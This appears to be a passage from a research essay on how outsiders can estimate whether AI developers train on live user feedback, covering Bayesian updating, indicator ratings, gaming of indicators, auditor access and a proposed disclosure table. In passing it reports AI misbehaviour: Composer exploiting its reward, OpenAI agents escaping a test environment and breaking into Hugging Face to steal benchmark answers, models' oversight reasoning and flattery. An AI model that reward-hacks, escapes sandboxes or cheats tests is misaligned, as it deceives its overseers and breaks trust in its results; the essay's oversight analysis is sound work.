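In the first hypothesis, the "next flagship" is the first model that OpenAI releases after December 5, 2026 and presents as its most capable. "10 percent of updates" means 10 percent of the rollouts with a nonzero advantage, because each RL update draws on many rollouts. Counting update steps would overstate the contribution of a loop like Cursor's, which can take 144 steps a month however little each one changes the model. The count should run until 90 days after release to include some training of the deployed model.

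OpenAI may never publish the figure that would settle this hypothesis. The other four hypotheses are easier to check, but none of them implies this one. For example, OpenAI could truthfully change its answer in the EU summary after adding some chats to a text dataset.

Detecting a shift also requires figures for two successive models. If live-use rewards drove 12 percent of updates in one flagship and 11 percent in the next, the first hypothesis would be true even though the share had fallen.

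### Updating by hand

Suppose an outsider gives the first hypothesis a 30 percent chance, which is odds of 3 to 7. The outsider then finds that the deployed model changes several times a day, and that the developer has advertised for engineers to turn user feedback into training signals. Let the likelihood ratios be 4 for the checkpoint changes and 1.5 for the advertisements. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the two signs are independent, the new odds are

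$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 4 \times 1.5 \approx 2.57$$

and the probability is 2.57 / 3.57, or 72 percent.

The signs probably aren't independent. A company that replaces its model several times a day needs engineers to handle data from its product, whatever rewards it uses. So the second ratio should compare only developers that already show the first sign:

$$LR_{\text{adverts} \mid \text{checkpoints}} = \frac{P(\text{adverts} \mid \text{hypothesis true, frequent checkpoints})}{P(\text{adverts} \mid \text{hypothesis false, frequent checkpoints})}$$

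Across all developers, perhaps 60 percent of those for which the hypothesis is true would post such advertisements, compared with 40 percent of the others, which gives the ratio of 1.5. Among developers with frequent checkpoints, the figures might be 66 and 60 percent, a ratio of only 1.1. Using the lower ratio, the odds are 1.89 and the probability is 65 percent.

| Ratio for checkpoints | Ratio for adverts | Odds | Probability |
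|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.57 | 72% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.89 | 65% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.29 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 49% |

Halving the checkpoint ratio from 4 to 2 lowers the answer by about 16 points, while correcting for the overlap lowers it by about 7. An outsider should therefore put more effort into estimating the checkpoint ratio. There are two good reasons to think that 4 is too high. First, a developer can release frequent checkpoints from simulated training. Second, the hypothesis is that live use supplies more than a tenth of the updates, and frequent checkpoints are better evidence of some live training than of that much.

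The result also depends on the starting probability. Starting from 10 percent instead of 30, likelihood ratios of 4 and 1.1 give only 33 percent. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should include the inputs, so that readers who disagree with one can replace it and recalculate.

Other groups of signs overlap in the same way. One decision to train on simulated office work could lead a developer to buy more environments and hire people to build them, and could also raise its models' scores on office tasks. An outsider can count the strongest of these signs in full, then count each of the others only for what it adds to the first.

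Once a forecast's deadline passes, outsiders can check how good their ratios were. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. If the hypothesis turned out false, a forecast of 72 percent would score 0.52 and one of 65 percent would score 0.42. One result proves little, but an outsider who regularly scored worse than the starting guesses would know to use smaller ratios.

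### Rating the indicators

In the table below, closeness is how directly an indicator depends on the mix of reward sources. Delay is the time between a change in the mix and the resulting change in the indicator. The ratings are judgments, and a different hypothesis would change some of them.

| Indicator | Closeness to the mix | Delay | Ease of faking or hiding | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
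| Explicit technical statement | High | Months | Hard to fake, easy to withhold | Few |
| Evaluator with training records | High | Weeks to months | Hard | Very few |
| System cards and legal summaries | Medium | Until the next release | Easy | Most |
| Job postings | Medium | Often appear first | Easy | Most |
| Frequent checkpoint changes | Medium, for live use only | Days | Moderate | Most |
| Behavioral signatures | Low to medium | Days to months | Moderate | Nearly all |
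| Uneven benchmark gains | Low | Months | Moderate | Nearly all |
| Spending on environments | Low | Months | Moderate | Few |
| Acquisitions and partnerships | Low | Often appear first | Hard | Some |
| RL compute ratio | Low | Months | Moderate | Few |
| Output statistics and open weights | Low | Months | Hard | Open-weight developers |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, which is how to measure how far AI companies have automated their own research. It proposes 14 metrics and assesses each one's feasibility, limitations and commercial sensitivity. It recommends combining the metrics because one can make up for another's weaknesses, but this works only when the weaknesses differ. A developer can quickly reword both its system card and its job postings, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between a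 job posting and a change that outsiders measured in the model itself.

### Statements and silence

An explicit technical statement identifies the reward source, whereas every indirect sign has other possible explanations. A developer also has little reason to invent an unflattering statement, such as Jackson and colleagues' description of two ways Composer had exploited Cursor's reward.

The simpler hypothesis is that a developer uses some live-use reward, again with a starting probability of 30 percent. If 20 percent of developers that use one would publish a clear account of it, and only 0.2 percent of the others would publish a false or badly exaggerated one, such an account has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability to 98 percent. It would take 12 independent signs with a ratio of 1.5 each to raise it at least as far, and few developers give outsiders that many.

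But a statement is strong evidence only for what it covers. The account from Jackson and colleagues leaves almost no doubt that Cursor used live-use rewards in March 2026. It would provide much weaker support for a claim that about 10 percent of updates used them, because it doesn't give the share. It also becomes less informative about Cursor's current training as time passes.

With the same figures, silence has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.998, or about 0.80, and lowers the probability only from 30 to 26 percent, because most developers would say nothing whether or not they use live rewards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows that silence is common on related matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing and methods behind their models. Only 7 companies agreed to submit a report, down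 from 14 the year before.

Silence would be informative if disclosure were normal. If 90 percent of developers with live-use rewards announced them, the probability that a silent developer used them would drop from 30 to 4 percent. A disclosure rule would therefore help outsiders interpret omissions from a report, provided that developers followed it.

### When developers know what outsiders watch

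The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks, which lose their value when developers train on the test questions, report results selectively or tune models to the raters' preferences.

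Outsiders who watch for reward sources face the deliberate version. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who call it adversarial Goodhart: someone games the measure on purpose. Developers could do this in at least three ways:

- They could reword reports and job postings, for example by replacing "rewards from user feedback" with "product quality".
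- They could build environments in-house instead of buying them, as some labs already do partly for secrecy.
- They could train away telltale habits. Safety training nearly eliminated o3's reasoning about oversight in one scenario, though OpenAI didn't present the training as a way to mislead outsiders.

So far, the documented secrecy is mostly aimed at competitors. If regulators began to act on these signs, developers would have a second reason to hide them.

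A gamed indicator can become worse than useless. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't advance the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. Earlier work had assumed that this discrepancy was independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that dependence between the two doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare.

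Their mathematics concerns someone who optimizes a measure, but the distinction is also useful for indicators. Suppose flattery increases in 40 percent of models trained on live-use rewards and 20 percent of other models, a ratio of 2. If the developers that use live-use rewards, who have the most to hide, learn to remove half of these cases, the ratio falls to 1 and flattery is no longer evidence. If they remove three-quarters, the ratio falls to 0.5 and flattery becomes evidence against live-use rewards. An outsider who initially put the probability of live-use rewards at 30 percent and still used the old ratio would raise it to 46 percent on seeing flattery, when the right answer was 18 percent.

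Outsiders can slow this down by keeping some test prompts private and replacing them regularly. They can also favor signs that developers can't hide without serious drawbacks. A developer that conceals live training by releasing checkpoints less often has to train on older data, which makes the training less reliable. But it could instead keep a fixed model on its API, where testers look, and update only the version inside its own app. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations. If Cursor trained a separate version for each, a tester with an ordinary account might never see the one that had changed most.

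### Evaluators with access to training records

An evaluator inside the company could avoid much of this guesswork. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigating such cases. Independent researchers would run the models involved, interview staff and apply automatic classifiers to the training data. They would try to trace the misbehavior to particular RL runs, and could request experiments that remove some of the data to see what changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

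Checking the reward mix would take much less work. Suppose a developer reports that it used live-use rewards to score under 1 percent of the rollouts that changed its model's weights. An auditor draws 100 of those rollouts at random and looks up what produced each score. About 10 of them should have live-use rewards if the true share is 10 percent, and about one if it is 1 percent. An auditor who took five or more as a sign of the higher share would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time in either case. It would be harder to make sure that the records are complete and that the developer doesn't choose the sample.

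Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well auditors can detect manipulated evidence. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and had an automated auditor decide whether each reported response was real or came from a different input. Access to the classifiers' internal layers mattered most for this task, but more queries and a larger auditing model helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate unfairness between groups. Nobody has run the same test on training records, but the result suggests that an auditor who needs to catch deception can't fully make up for shallow access with more data.

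Actual access has been narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. In their own account, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, the investigators write that earlier incidents from training were out of scope and that, except where noted, OpenAI made no further redactions important to their conclusions.

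Other visits have gone further. According to METR's list of publications, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. Access hasn't always led reviewers to agree with the company. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of a later Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

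In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see records of training processes and compute allocation, among others. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now, so a favorable audit in the next few years would still depend partly on trusting the company. They also warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor would have to repeat the sample regularly for a model that changes every five hours.

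### A minimal disclosure table

Developers could answer most of the open questions by publishing five items for each model. The right-hand column shows what Cursor has already published about Composer's live training.

| Item | What the developer would report | Cursor's live training |
|---|---|---|
| RL rollouts | Share by reward source, counting only rollouts that changed the weights | Not published |
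| RL compute | Share by reward source, including the graders' computing | Not published |
| Longest task horizon | Longest time between an action and the last event that affects its score | Feedback usually within an hour |
| Live data | Whether it supplied rewards, text to imitate or neither | Users' responses supplied rewards |
| Known reward hacks | Each hack, the reward source it exploited and the repair | Broken tool calls and needless questions, both repaired |

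The developer could report shares in bands of under 1 percent, 1 to 10 percent, 10 to 50 percent, and over 50 percent, which would be enough to settle the first hypothesis about OpenAI. It should report shares of rollouts and compute separately because the two can differ enormously. It should also give the horizon for each reward source, since long horizons matter to the argument about long-run goals even when a closed verifier supplies the score.

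Some of these items extend questions already in the transparency index, such as which user data went into training, what each training stage optimized and how the company allocated its computing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) offers a useful pattern for the next step. Charnock and Mehta weigh the benefits and limits of disclosing each type of information and consider how to reduce the risks. They intend their framework for both public system cards and private reports to regulators.

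A rival could learn from the table which rewards a successful developer relies on. Reporting bands instead of exact figures would hide the exact recipe, and Cursor has already published three of the five items for its live training. Developers could give exact figures to an auditor on-site under a nondisclosure agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for sensitive information. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect some sensitive metrics confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. But those totals can't show what any one developer does, so the public would still need the bands or an auditor's signed conclusion.

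Barber and Denain found that people in the industry don't agree on what counts as one environment or one task, so the table counts rollouts instead. The developer would classify each rollout by where the information in its score came from. For example, a rollout scored by a reward model trained on users' reactions would count as live use. Rollouts with several rewards could go in a separate "mixed" row that lists the sources.

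Some cases would remain arguable, but clear written definitions can make such judgments fairly consistent. In the transparency index, two people independently scored 1,300 items and disagreed on 138. If each awarded points on about 31 percent of items, the initial average, their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was about 0.75. The developers' staff would need to judge rollouts at least as consistently, and an auditor could check a sample.

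Reporting five items should take developers less time than the transparency index, which gave participants four weeks to answer 100 questions, with up to two more weeks on request. One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy. The training software already has to send each rollout to a grader, so it can record which one. Matching computing to reward sources would take more work, especially when several sources share the same chips. Searching for reward hacks would take the most work, but developers only have to list the ones they already know about.

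A rule could also exempt small developers by using the threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).
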